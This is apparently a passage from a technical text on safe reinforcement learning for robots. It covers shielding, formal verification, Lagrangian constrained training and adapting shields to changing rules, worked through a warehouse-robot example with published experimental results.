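A shield that checks every decision uses computing time even where the policy is already safe. If the policy is fixed, an engineer can use *formal verification* to look in advance for ranges of inputs where the check is unnecessary. A verifier receives a neural network, a range of inputs and a description of a forbidden output. It either proves that no input in the range produces the forbidden output or returns an input that does.

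Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* why tests alone do not suffice. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two simulated navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. In Particle World, where an agent steers around obstacles on a flat surface, the five reached the target in about 95 per cent of runs, and none collided in 100 random trials. The verifier still found inputs for which each of the five would act unsafely.

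Their method divides the space of possible inputs into regions and tests samples from each. A region with an unsafe sample needs the shield. A verifier then checks every possible input in the regions that appear safe, and reclassifies a region as unsafe if it finds a counterexample. In Particle World this left about 60,000 small unsafe regions, too many to search quickly while the agent is running, so they merged neighbouring regions into larger ones. The merged regions include some safe inputs, which makes the shield run more often than necessary but does not weaken the guarantee.

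| | Shield always active | Shield active only where needed |
|---|---|---|
| Particle World: share of steps with the shield active | 100% | 29–45% |
| Particle World: computing time relative to no shield | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation: share of steps with the shield active | 100% | 1–62% |
| Mapless Navigation: computing time relative to no shield | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

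Verification took about 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy in Particle World. Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time in Mapless Navigation, a task in which a robot finds its way using only local sensors. The results for that task therefore carry only a probabilistic guarantee.

The method suits a policy that will not change, because a map of safe regions, unlike an ordinary shield, describes one particular network. The engineer would have to redraw the map after even a small amount of further training.

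### Measuring a shielded policy

The obvious measure is a count of violations, which should come from something other than the shield. If the shield wrongly locates the robot outside the loading area, a camera above the area would record a violation that is missing from the shield's own log.

Zero violations in a test do not imply zero risk. Suppose each run has an unknown probability $p$ of a violation and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which that chance is still at least 5 per cent satisfies

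$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ runs without a violation, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below about $3/n$. Corsi and colleagues ran 100 trials without a collision, which shows only that the risk of collision is below about 3 per cent. In a further evaluation, the same five policies collided at rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent without a shield. If these are percentages of runs, even the worst policy was more likely than not to complete 100 trials without a collision and without a shield. Showing that a risk is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation, all in conditions like those in which the robot will work.

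The intervention rate measures how often the shield overrides the policy. In Particle World, the shield overrode between 5.3 and 11 per cent of actions. With a mask, there is no proposed action to override, so the closest equivalent is the total probability that the policy gives to blocked actions, which is 0.80 at the warehouse junction. For continuous masks, Krasowski and colleagues use a measure based on the size of the permitted range. Intervention rates for different kinds of shield are therefore often not comparable.

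The number of interventions is also a poor estimate of the number of accidents prevented. In 1,000 deliveries, the warehouse shield blocks the short route about 800 times. Without the shield, the robot would have entered the loading area on about 80 of those trips, so about nine in ten interventions stop a trip that would have ended harmlessly. A sudden rise in the intervention rate is still useful, since it suggests that the robot has reached places where its policy no longer fits the rule.

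The loss of performance is best judged by comparison with the best policy that obeys the same limit. At the junction, that policy always takes the wide route and earns 8. With the mask, the robot loses 2.2 points. The rule itself accounts for 1.45 of them, since no permitted policy can earn more than 8. The other 0.75 are lost because the robot's policy never adapted to the rule. This second part of the loss is 2.55 with the fixed fallback and only 0.15 with the policy's next choice. Further training under the same limit could recover at most this second part.

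Average return can obscure the fact that a robot sometimes gets stuck. If one delivery in 50 ends in a deadlock, the average falls by only a few per cent and the violation count stays at zero. The share of deliveries completed and the longest time the robot spends without progress would both reveal the problem.

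## Fine-tuning the policy under a cost budget with Lagrange multipliers

Unlike a shield, constrained training adjusts the policy network's weights until the expected cost is within a budget. Suppose the budget at the junction is 0.05 entries into the loading area per delivery. The trained policy averages 0.083, which exceeds the budget, so it needs fine-tuning.

### Turning a budget into a price

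Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the budget. The *Lagrangian* combines them with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The constrained problem is the same as

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to minimize the Lagrangian. If the policy exceeds the budget, the adversary can raise $\lambda$ without limit and drive the Lagrangian to minus infinity. The adversary can do no better than $\lambda = 0$ when the policy is within the budget, which leaves $J(\pi)$. The best policy against this adversary is therefore the one with the highest return among those within the budget.

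Algorithms usually work on the problem in the opposite order, $\min_\lambda \max_\pi$. For a fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, so the multiplier is a penalty per entry. The algorithm must then find the right penalty.

| Multiplier | Short route: $10 - 0.10\lambda$ | Wide route: $8 - 0.02\lambda$ | Long route | Best choice | Expected cost |
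|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | Short | 0.10 |
| 20 | 8 | 7.6 | 5 | Short | 0.10 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 | Short or wide | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| 30 | 7 | 7.4 | 5 | Wide | 0.02 |
| 160 | −6 | 4.8 | 5 | Long | 0 |

Below 25, the learner prefers the short route and spends twice the budget. Above 25, it prefers the wide route and leaves more than half the budget unused. At exactly 25 the two routes are worth the same, and the budget determines how to mix them. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$ and the wide route otherwise, then

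$$0.10\,p + 0.02\,(1-p) = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.375,$$

and the expected return is $0.375 \times 10 + 0.625 \times 8 = 8.75$. No policy within the budget can do better. At a price of 25 no route is worth more than 7.5, so a policy's return is at most 7.5 plus 25 times its cost, and with a cost of 0.05 or less that comes to at most 8.75.

The best policy randomizes between routes because no single route uses exactly the whole budget. A robot that must always take the same route can do no better than the wide one, which has a return of 8. The multiplier also measures how much the budget limits the return, which would rise by 0.25 for each additional 0.01 in the budget.

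A probabilistic shield with the same number, 0.05, as its threshold enforces a different rule. It blocks the short route altogether, which limits the return to 8. The constrained policy takes the short route on three deliveries in eight and earns 8.75. Over 50 deliveries, it enters the loading area 2.5 times on average and at least once with probability 0.92. For a robot that always takes the wide route, those figures are 1 and 0.64.

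### Why the price oscillates

The standard algorithm alternates between two steps. The policy step improves the policy for the reward $r - \lambda c$. The multiplier step compares the measured cost $\hat J_C$ with the budget:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K_I\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises after the policy exceeds its cost budget and falls after the policy stays under it, and the constant $K_I$ sets how fast. Suppose that $K_I = 200$, the cost measurements are exact, and each policy step reaches the best route for the current multiplier.

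| Round | Multiplier | Route | Cost minus budget | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | +0.05 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | Short | +0.05 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | Short | +0.05 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | Wide | −0.03 | 24 |
| 5 | 24 | Short | +0.05 | 34 |
| 6 | 34 | Wide | −0.03 | 28 |
| 7 | 28 | Wide | −0.03 | 22 |
| 8 | 22 | Short | +0.05 | 32 |
| 9 | 32 | Wide | −0.03 | 26 |
| 10 | 26 | Wide | −0.03 | 20 |
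| 11 | 20 | Short | +0.05 | 30 |

Round 12 repeats round 4, and the cycle continues forever. In each cycle of eight rounds, the robot takes the short route three times, a share of 0.375, and its average cost is exactly 0.05. Averaged over a cycle, the robot therefore behaves like the best policy, but it does not do so in any single round. An engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a robot that always takes the short route or always takes the wide route.

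In practice each policy step is small, so these jumps become gradual oscillations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains them with control theory. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it acts as an integral controller. It keeps rising while the cost exceeds the budget and peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The large penalty then pushes the cost well below it. Proofs that the method converges rely on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that this may let training pass through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

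### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

PPO-Lagrangian combines the multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. In the version that Stooke and colleagues use, each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of steps and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the expected cost $\hat J_C$ from the batch and update the multiplier.
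3. Update two critics, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost.
4. Use the critics to estimate the *advantage* of each recorded action, which is how much more reward, or cost, it leads to than the policy's average in that state.
5. Adjust the policy to make actions with a high combined advantage more likely, within PPO's limit.

Apart from the limit, the combined advantage in the last step is

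$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $A_r$ is the advantage in reward and $A_c$ the advantage in cost. The division keeps the size of the update stable, since a multiplier of 30 would otherwise make the update many times larger. The critics are separate because the multiplier can change quickly. A single critic for $r - \lambda c$ would be out of date after every change of price, whereas two critics need only a new weighting.

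At the junction, the trained policy has an expected return of 9.45 and an expected cost of 0.083. The short route's advantage is therefore 0.55 in reward and 0.017 in cost. With a multiplier of 30, the combined advantages before the division are 0.04 for the short route, 0.44 for the wide route and −1.96 for the long route. The first update mostly moves probability from the long route, the only one without risk, to the wide route. The short route loses its probability only later, as the policy's average value rises above the short route's.

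### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues replace the running total with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that reacts to the present error (P), its accumulated total (I) and its rate of change (D). After each batch, the algorithm computes

$$\Delta = \hat J_C - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + \Delta), \qquad D = \max\big(0,\; \hat J_C - \hat J_C^{\,\text{previous}}\big)$$

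$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,D\big)$$

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the ordinary method. If past violations add up to 0.30 and $K_I = 100$, the ordinary multiplier is 30 whether the latest cost was 0.09 or 0.03. With $K_P = 200$, it is 38 in the first case and 26 in the second, so the multiplier starts to fall as soon as the cost is within the budget. The $K_D$ term can raise the multiplier before any violation. If the cost rises from 0.02 to 0.04, still within the budget, $K_D = 200$ adds 4 to the multiplier. This term is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows an improvement.

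The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals across an arena with hazards that add to the cost. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. With the ordinary method, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. A larger $K_I$ shrank the oscillations but also lowered the return, because the multiplier swung between extremes and left the robot little chance to learn its task. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation for values of $K_I$ above 0.0001 and kept returns fairly high for values up to about 0.1 in one of the hardest tasks. An engineer can therefore misjudge $K_I$ by a factor of a hundred or more and still get a usable result.

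*Saute RL* (2022), however, compared the PID method with an ordinary Lagrangian method on several tasks and found no significant difference in performance, even after considerable tuning. Stooke and colleagues had added up violations over the whole of training, where oscillations count heavily, while *Saute RL* looked at the spread of costs across individual runs.

### Limiting each step instead

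Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the budget. It relies on a bound on how much the expected return or cost can differ between two similar policies. In outline, each update looks for the change of weights $x$ that solves

$$\max_x \; g \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C + b \cdot x \le d, \qquad D(x) \le \delta$$

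where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the return and the cost, and $D(x)$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities change. The limit $\delta$ defines a *trust region*, within which these straight-line predictions remain roughly accurate.

According to Stooke and colleagues, this method nearly guarantees that the constraint holds at every iteration, but each update needs a time-consuming search for an acceptable step. The guarantee is approximate because the algorithm estimates the gradients and the cost from samples. Stooke and colleagues also cite a comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as this method or better.

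CPO has difficulty starting from a trained policy that already breaks the new rule. Suppose an update can move at most 0.05 of probability from one route to another. Moving that much from the short route to the long one lowers the robot's expected cost by only 0.005, so getting from 0.083 down to the budget of 0.05 takes seven updates. Before the seventh, no permitted update satisfies the budget, and the algorithm needs a separate recovery rule, such as taking steps that only reduce the cost. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, ruled out such methods for their own work because their robots did not satisfy the constraint at the start.

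### When a price is enough

Solving the problem in the order $\min_\lambda \max_\pi$ gives a value at least as high as the true constrained optimum. Any difference is the *duality gap*, and with a gap the algorithm would be solving the wrong problem. At the junction there is none, since both orders give 8.75. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this holds for constrained MDPs in general, under two assumptions:

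- The rewards and costs are bounded.
- At least one policy stays strictly below the budget. This is *Slater's condition*, and at the junction the long route satisfies it.

The return is a complicated function of the policy's probabilities, so the proof instead describes each policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its return and cost are also the averages of theirs. A graph of the best return against the budget therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. This means that some straight line touches the curve from above at the chosen budget, and the slope of that line is the right multiplier. At the junction, the curve rises from a return of 5 at zero cost to 8 at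 0.02 and 10 at 0.10. The slopes between these points are 150 and 25, which are the two multipliers at which the best route changes.

Slater's condition fails for a budget of zero if costs are never negative, because no policy can have a cost below zero. At the junction, any multiplier above 150 still enforces a zero budget, but in other problems the curve may be vertical at zero cost, and then no finite multiplier is large enough.

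The theorem covers every possible policy, and a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network can come close to any policy. If the total difference in action probabilities is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the loss is at most

$$\big(B_0 + \lambda B\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest reward and cost in a single step, and $\lambda$ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter budget. With $B_0 = B = 1$, $\lambda = 25$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the loss is at most 2.6, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. They add that most networks in use do not meet this condition. A typical network for continuous actions outputs only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a single distribution. It cannot represent a policy that passes an obstacle on the left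 half the time and on the right half the time, and never drives into the middle.

The paper's convergence result also assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for every value of the multiplier. Its experiments test this in a small grid world where the shortest path crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. When an exact planner found the best path for each multiplier value, the duality gap vanished. When the algorithm took only one learning step per value, the gap shrank more slowly. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases, but an agent with a very coarse representation of the grid never learned a successful policy.

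Even without a duality gap, the optimal multiplier does not determine what the robot should do. At a multiplier of 24.9, the value of the Lagrangian problem is 8.755, within 0.005 of the optimum, yet the best policy always takes the short route and incurs twice the budgeted cost. At exactly 25, every mixture of the short and wide routes scores the same, so nothing leads the learner to the mixture with 0.375. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues more generally that some constrained problems have solutions that no fixed weighting of reward and cost will produce, and rules out a duality gap as the cause. Its remedy is to include the multiplier in the state that the policy observes and to keep updating it while the agent runs. The warehouse robot would then keep alternating between routes, as in the cycle above, and its average cost would settle at the budget. An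 actor that outputs probabilities may also reach the right mixture if the multiplier settles slowly enough, but a fixed multiplier alone does not hold it there.

A duality gap can also appear when engineers do not know the transition probabilities exactly. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers policies that must stay within the budget for every probability in a range. It gives an example with a positive duality gap that disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The proof by averaging fails because different policies may have different worst cases. Multiplier methods therefore have less theoretical support when the policy must stay within the budget despite an uncertain model.

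### Starting from a trained policy

Most research on these algorithms starts with random weights. An untrained robot rarely reaches the loading area, whereas fine-tuning starts with a robot that reaches it efficiently and therefore breaks the new rule more often. If the multiplier starts at zero, the first round makes the problem worse because it trains on the old reward alone, which pushes the robot further towards the short route and raises its cost from 0.083 towards 0.10.

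A high initial multiplier avoids this but can stop the robot from doing its task. With a multiplier above 150, the long route is the best choice at the junction. If the robot can also stay at its charging station, a high enough multiplier makes staying there always the best choice. The robot then gathers no experience of driving or docking, and further updates may erode those skills. The multiplier will eventually fall, but by then the robot may have to relearn part of its job.

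The right multiplier also depends on the units. If the warehouse measured return in cents instead of euros, the best multiplier at the junction would be 2,500 instead of 25. Stooke and colleagues scale the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient, which makes 1 a natural first multiplier. In their tests, training then went almost identically when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller. An engineer who can measure two existing policies can instead get a first multiplier by dividing the difference in their returns by the difference in their costs. For the short and wide routes, this gives 2/0.08 = 25.

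The old reward critic is often missing, and the new cost has no trained critic yet. Updates based on untrained critics are mostly noise and can damage a good policy, so it is sensible to run the policy for a while and train both critics on the results before changing its weights.

One way to protect the original task is to swap the two goals and minimise the cost subject to a lower limit on the return, with the multiplier on the return. Bohez and colleagues did this to obtain smooth, energy-efficient movements from robots that still completed their tasks. Their robots learned from scratch, so they could not meet the limit at first and the multiplier could grow very large. To prevent this, they bounded the multiplier and gave reward and cost weights that add up to 1. A trained policy, by contrast, already meets the limit. With a minimum return of 8.5, the warehouse robot would start at 9.45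 and could lower its cost until it took the short route a quarter of the time, for a cost of 0.04. The warehouse then controls how much performance it gives up, but the number of entries depends on what training can achieve.

### Experiments with trained robots

Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, tested whether training a robot on a task before adding a safety rule helps. A simulated robot had to find an object in a kitchen, pick it up and carry it to another place, using only a depth camera and the goal's coordinates. Every other object was supposed to end up where it started. They first trained the robot without this rule for 20 million steps, then fine-tuned it for another 25 million with a fixed penalty for the distance it moved other objects. The results are averages over five training runs, tested in kitchens and with objects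 the robot had not seen before.

| Training | Task completed | Completed without disturbing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Task only, 20 million steps | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Task only, 45 million steps | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Task for 20 million steps, then penalty for 25 million | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| Penalty from the start, 45 million steps | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, first multiplier 1, 45 million steps | 30.8% | 15.2% |
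| PPO-Lagrangian, first multiplier 15, 45 million steps | 0% | 0% |

The robot could still do its task after fine-tuning. Its success rate was 2.6 points lower than that of a robot trained for equally long on the task alone, but its rate of clean successes was 11 points higher. In about 5 per cent of runs, the fine-tuned robot moved an object out of the way and put it back, which the rule allowed. But it still often broke the rule, leaving something out of place in about four in ten of the tasks it completed.

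A penalty of 15 improved robots that already knew the task, but applying it from the start of training kept new robots from learning the task. Many of the new robots learned to pick up the object, collect the reward for doing so and end the run within a few steps, before they could disturb anything.

The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian supports fine-tuning over training from scratch, but it does not show whether an adjustable multiplier is better than a fixed penalty for a robot that is already trained. Ni and colleagues do not list PPO-Lagrangian among the fine-tuned policies, so its poor results may come from the lack of prior training rather than from the multiplier. Their budget was also zero, and the total cost of a run could never be negative, so the multiplier could rise but never fall, even if it started too high.

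*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) used a similar order of training within a single run. A wheeled robot had to reach targets without a map and obey three rules: no turning back and forth on the spot, no turning through more than 180 degrees, and no turning away from a target when the path ahead is clear. Each breach added 1 to the cost. The multipliers stayed at zero until the robot had succeeded in more than 60 per cent of its last 100 attempts. After that, they changed at a tenth of the policy's learning rate, and together they could make up at most half of the total weight.

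With ordinary PPO, the robot succeeded about 87 per cent of the time and broke the three rules about 13, 3 and 17 times per run. The modified method raised the success rate to about 95 per cent and almost eliminated the breaches. Unmodified PPO-Lagrangian also reduced the breaches but did not reach a high success rate. These rules were easy to reconcile with the task because pointless turning also wastes the robot's time, so a ban on the fastest route would be a harder test.

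Strict physical limits have proved harder to meet. In *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kicki, Tateo and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to move a heavy object while keeping it upright and staying within the arm's motor limits, and to hit a puck in air hockey while keeping its mallet on the table. Two Lagrangian methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, and a relative of CPO failed to learn either task well, which Kicki and colleagues attribute to the combination of strict constraints. Their own method, which also adjusts multipliers, succeeded by planning whole movements and using the known formulas for the constraints instead of learning them by trial and error. All of these policies were trained from scratch, so the results don't show whether a policy that had already mastered the movement would have done better.

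### What it means to meet the budget

If training converges to a policy within the budget, that policy's expected cost is guaranteed to be at most $d$ in the environment that supplied the training data. Individual runs can still have far higher costs. *Saute RL* reports costs measured during training for a simulated car that drives to a goal among hazards.

| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in about 1 run in 10 | Cost exceeded in about 1 run in 100 | Task score |
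|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 | 2.91 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Lagrangian with a limit on the worst runs | 1.0 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

The PID method had the lowest average cost of the three methods that constrain only the average, but its worst runs were worse than those of the unconstrained car. The last two methods target individual runs. Sauté, the paper's own method, adds safety information to the state and tries to keep almost every run within the limit. Both methods lowered the car's task score.

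Bohez and colleagues make the constraint stricter by using a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state, so that the limit applies to the expected future from every state the robot visits. A walking robot then has to keep up its speed throughout, whereas a limit on the average would let it alternate between running and standing still. Each limit still applies to an expectation, so an unlucky outcome can violate it.

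The average also covers only situations that occur in training, weighted by how often they occur. Corsi and colleagues used a verifier to search all possible inputs to their networks for breaches, for up to 36 hours per search. They tested 60 policies from ordinary training and 60 from constrained training, all with good success rates.

| Rule | Ordinary policies: breach found | Constrained policies: breach found | Constrained policies: proven to comply | Constrained policies: no answer |
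|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 60 | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turn of more than 180 degrees | 51 | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when the path is clear | 60 | 9 | 34 | 17 |

Constrained training helped a great deal, and the verifier proved many of the policies safe, which training alone could not do. But more than a third of the policies could still turn back and forth for some input, even though breaches had almost vanished during training. The budget gave those inputs little weight because they rarely came up in training. A robot that moves to a new building may encounter them often, and it may also have learned to avoid something that merely coincided with the cost in training.

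The guarantee does not cover violations during training. If each round of the junction example used 1,000 deliveries, the robot would enter the loading area about 300 times in the first three rounds and about 400 times in the next eight. Training in a simulator uses only computing time, but training in a real warehouse would cause as many entries as years of normal operation on the wide route, assuming a few dozen deliveries a week and one entry per 50 deliveries.

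Finally, the engineer has to check that the installed policy meets the budget, and the best constrained policy leaves no margin for this because it uses the whole budget. At its true rate of 0.05, a robot enters the loading area about 50 times in 1,000 deliveries, give or take 7. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.05, the engineer would have to see 38 entries or fewer, which happens only about one time in 20 with this policy. It is better to train with a stricter budget than the one used in the test. A training budget of 0.04 lowers the best return from 8.75 to 8.5, and a policy that meets it would pass a test of 5,000 deliveries about 96 per cent of the time.

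## Changing the rule again while the system is in use

A warehouse that closes its loading area this month may close a second area next month, reopen the first, or tighten its limit on entries. The methods differ in how much of the earlier work they can reuse after such a change.

A worst-case shield keeps its model of the floor when the rule changes. Closing another area only adds forbidden states, and every state that was dangerous before is still dangerous, so the backward computation can continue from where it stopped. Reopening an area means starting the computation again, because the stored set of dangerous states does not record which ban made each state dangerous. A probabilistic shield can adopt a new risk threshold at once, because it only has to compare the stored risks with a different number. Adding a forbidden area takes longer because it changes the risks themselves.

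A policy fine-tuned under a cost budget needs new training whenever the rule changes. If the warehouse cuts the budget at the junction from 0.05 to 0.01 entries per delivery, the best policy changes from a mix of the short and wide routes to an even mix of the wide and long ones, and the right multiplier rises from 25 to 150. The engineer has to train the robot towards the new mix and repeat the tests. If a different area closes, the cost critic also has to learn a new cost.

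An engineer who knows which changes are likely can do part of this work in advance.

### Shields for a family of rules

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, prepare for a whole family of rules. The engineer lists basic rules, each of which forbids a set of states, and any combination of them may apply at a given time. If 12 areas of a warehouse might close, there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. The *dynamic shield* needs only 12 computations in advance, one for each area. After a change, it combines the stored shields for the closed areas in two steps:

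1. In each state, keep only the actions that all of these shields allow.
2. Remove every state with no action left, then every action that might lead to such a state, and repeat until nothing changes.

The second step is necessary because two bans can conflict. Suppose a one-way passage ends at a fork between areas A and B. If only one area is closed, the robot can turn into the other. If both are closed, no action at the fork satisfies both shields, so the robot must stay out of the passage, even though each shield alone would let it in.

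The combined shield allows the same actions as a shield computed from scratch on the same abstraction. Any controller that obeys both rules also obeys each one separately, so it uses only actions that remain after the first step. The second step is the usual backward computation, but it runs faster because many actions have already been removed from the model. To reopen an area, the engineer leaves out its shield. If a broken actuator makes some actions impossible, the same argument applies, and the engineer can delete those actions and repeat the second step.

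Probabilistic shields are harder to combine. If an action has a 0.04 risk of entering area A and a 0.04 risk of entering area B, two separate shields with thresholds of 0.05 will both allow it, but its total risk may be 0.08. Even when two shields each keep total risk within a limit, the merged shield can exceed that limit, so Heck and colleagues check safety again after every merge.

Corsi and colleagues tested dynamic shields on a simulated robot in unknown terrain. The shield had information only about obstacles inside a 2-unit-wide square around the robot, and any grid cell in that square could contain one. With the coarsest grid, they stored 400 shields instead of $2^{400}$. Preparation took minutes on a personal computer.

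| Width of a grid cell | Building the abstraction | Computing the stored shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

In 70 random navigation problems, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than recomputing it. The robot never collided, though it sometimes got stuck. The simulated robot chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so a physical robot of this kind could not wait several seconds at each step. A delay of a few seconds would not matter in a warehouse that changes its floor plan overnight.

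When the rule changes, the robot may also be outside the new shield's winning region, where that shield does not guarantee safety. Corsi and colleagues solve this problem for newly discovered obstacles by keeping the old shield in use until the robot reaches a state from which the new one can keep it safe. Each shield treats everything outside a square area as forbidden, so the robot could stay safely inside that area forever. They prove that with this method the robot always has a safe action, provided that the obstacles do not move.

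That proof does not cover an operator's decision to close an area, because the old shield would still let the robot drive through that area. The operator would have to announce the closure early enough for each robot to reach the new winning region.

### Adding requirements to a policy that outputs probabilities

The next change might be a liveness requirement, such as "keep returning to the charging station". Blocking actions cannot enforce this on a fixed policy that hardly ever turns towards the station. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces shields, called STARs, that also raise the probability of useful actions. They work with any trained policy that gives every action some probability, so a deterministic policy needs a little added randomness first.

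The method starts by computing a *strategy template* from the rule and a graph of the possible transitions. The template marks three kinds of action:

- The agent must never take an *unsafe* action.
- The agent must eventually stop taking a *co-live* action.
- The agent must keep taking actions from a *live group* if it keeps returning to states where they are available.

At each step, the shield adjusts the policy's probability $\mu(a)$ for each marked action:

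$$
\mu'(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, n & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, m & \text{if } a \text{ is in a live group} \end{cases}
$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action, and $m$ is the number of opportunities it has missed since it last took an action from the group. The *enforcement parameter* $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The shield replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

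Suppose the warehouse robot turns off towards its charging station with probability 0.1 and otherwise drives on. With $\gamma = 0.1$, ten missed turns raise the probability of turning to $1.1/2 = 0.55$. With $\gamma = 1$, they raise it to $10.1/11 \approx 0.92$. The threshold eventually makes the turn certain by removing the option of driving on. With $\theta = 0.05$, this happens after 170 missed turns if $\gamma = 0.1$ and after 17 if $\gamma = 1$. The count returns to zero when the robot turns off. An operator can change $\gamma$ while the robot is running, for example by raising it when the battery is low.

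Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the rule if it starts in the winning region. The shield needs the transition graph but not the transition probabilities. One version treats chance events as an opponent's moves and guarantees the rule whatever happens, while the other guarantees it with probability 1. For example, a door that has some chance of opening at each attempt will eventually open, and the size of the chance affects only how long that takes.

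They also prove that, if every state is in the winning region, some choice of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ keeps the expected discounted reward as close as desired to the original policy's. For average reward, the proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and it covers only certain liveness rules. These results show that good settings exist, but the engineer still has to find them.

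When a new requirement arrives, the algorithm computes its template and merges it with the existing one, resolving any conflicts. The guarantee carries over only if the agent is then in the winning region of the combined requirements. If a robot can always drive back to every relevant place, adding liveness requirements never shrinks this region. If an actuator fails permanently, the algorithm marks the lost actions as unsafe and resolves the resulting conflicts. If the fault is temporary, the algorithm leaves those actions out of the template for a while. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that instead revises its specification when the environment violates an assumption, while guaranteeing that safety and liveness persist.

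Anand and colleagues tested STARs on 383 random grids, each 5 to 13 cells wide. They trained a robot to maximise its average reward, then required it to keep visiting a certain region, and recorded 100,000 steps on each grid. For comparison, they made the policy more random without directing it anywhere. At a similar average reward, the robot with STARs visited the region much more often. Raising $\gamma$ increased visits and reduced reward, and both effects were stronger when the region was far from the places that gave reward.

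In a second test, Anand and colleagues took a simulated lunar lander trained to touch down safely anywhere and used STARs to make it land on the pad. They published recordings of this test but no success rates. The grid experiments measured the effect of $\gamma$, but neither they nor the lander test measured how quickly STARs adapt to a new rule or a lost action. The researchers also had no access to the closest competing tools, so they could not compare STARs with other shields.

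### Training for a range of budgets

Constrained training can also prepare a policy for later changes to a safety limit. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy that receives the cost budget as an input, so an operator can tighten the limit by changing one number. An ordinary policy has no such input, so the engineer has to plan to include it before the original training.

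A network that takes the budget as an input and is trained at three budgets may still behave badly at a fourth. Yao and colleagues first train critics to estimate reward and cost at budgets the robot has not tried. The critics combine features of the state and action with features of the budget. The algorithm then calculates, for many budgets, the action probabilities that would earn the most reward within each budget, and trains the policy to reproduce them.

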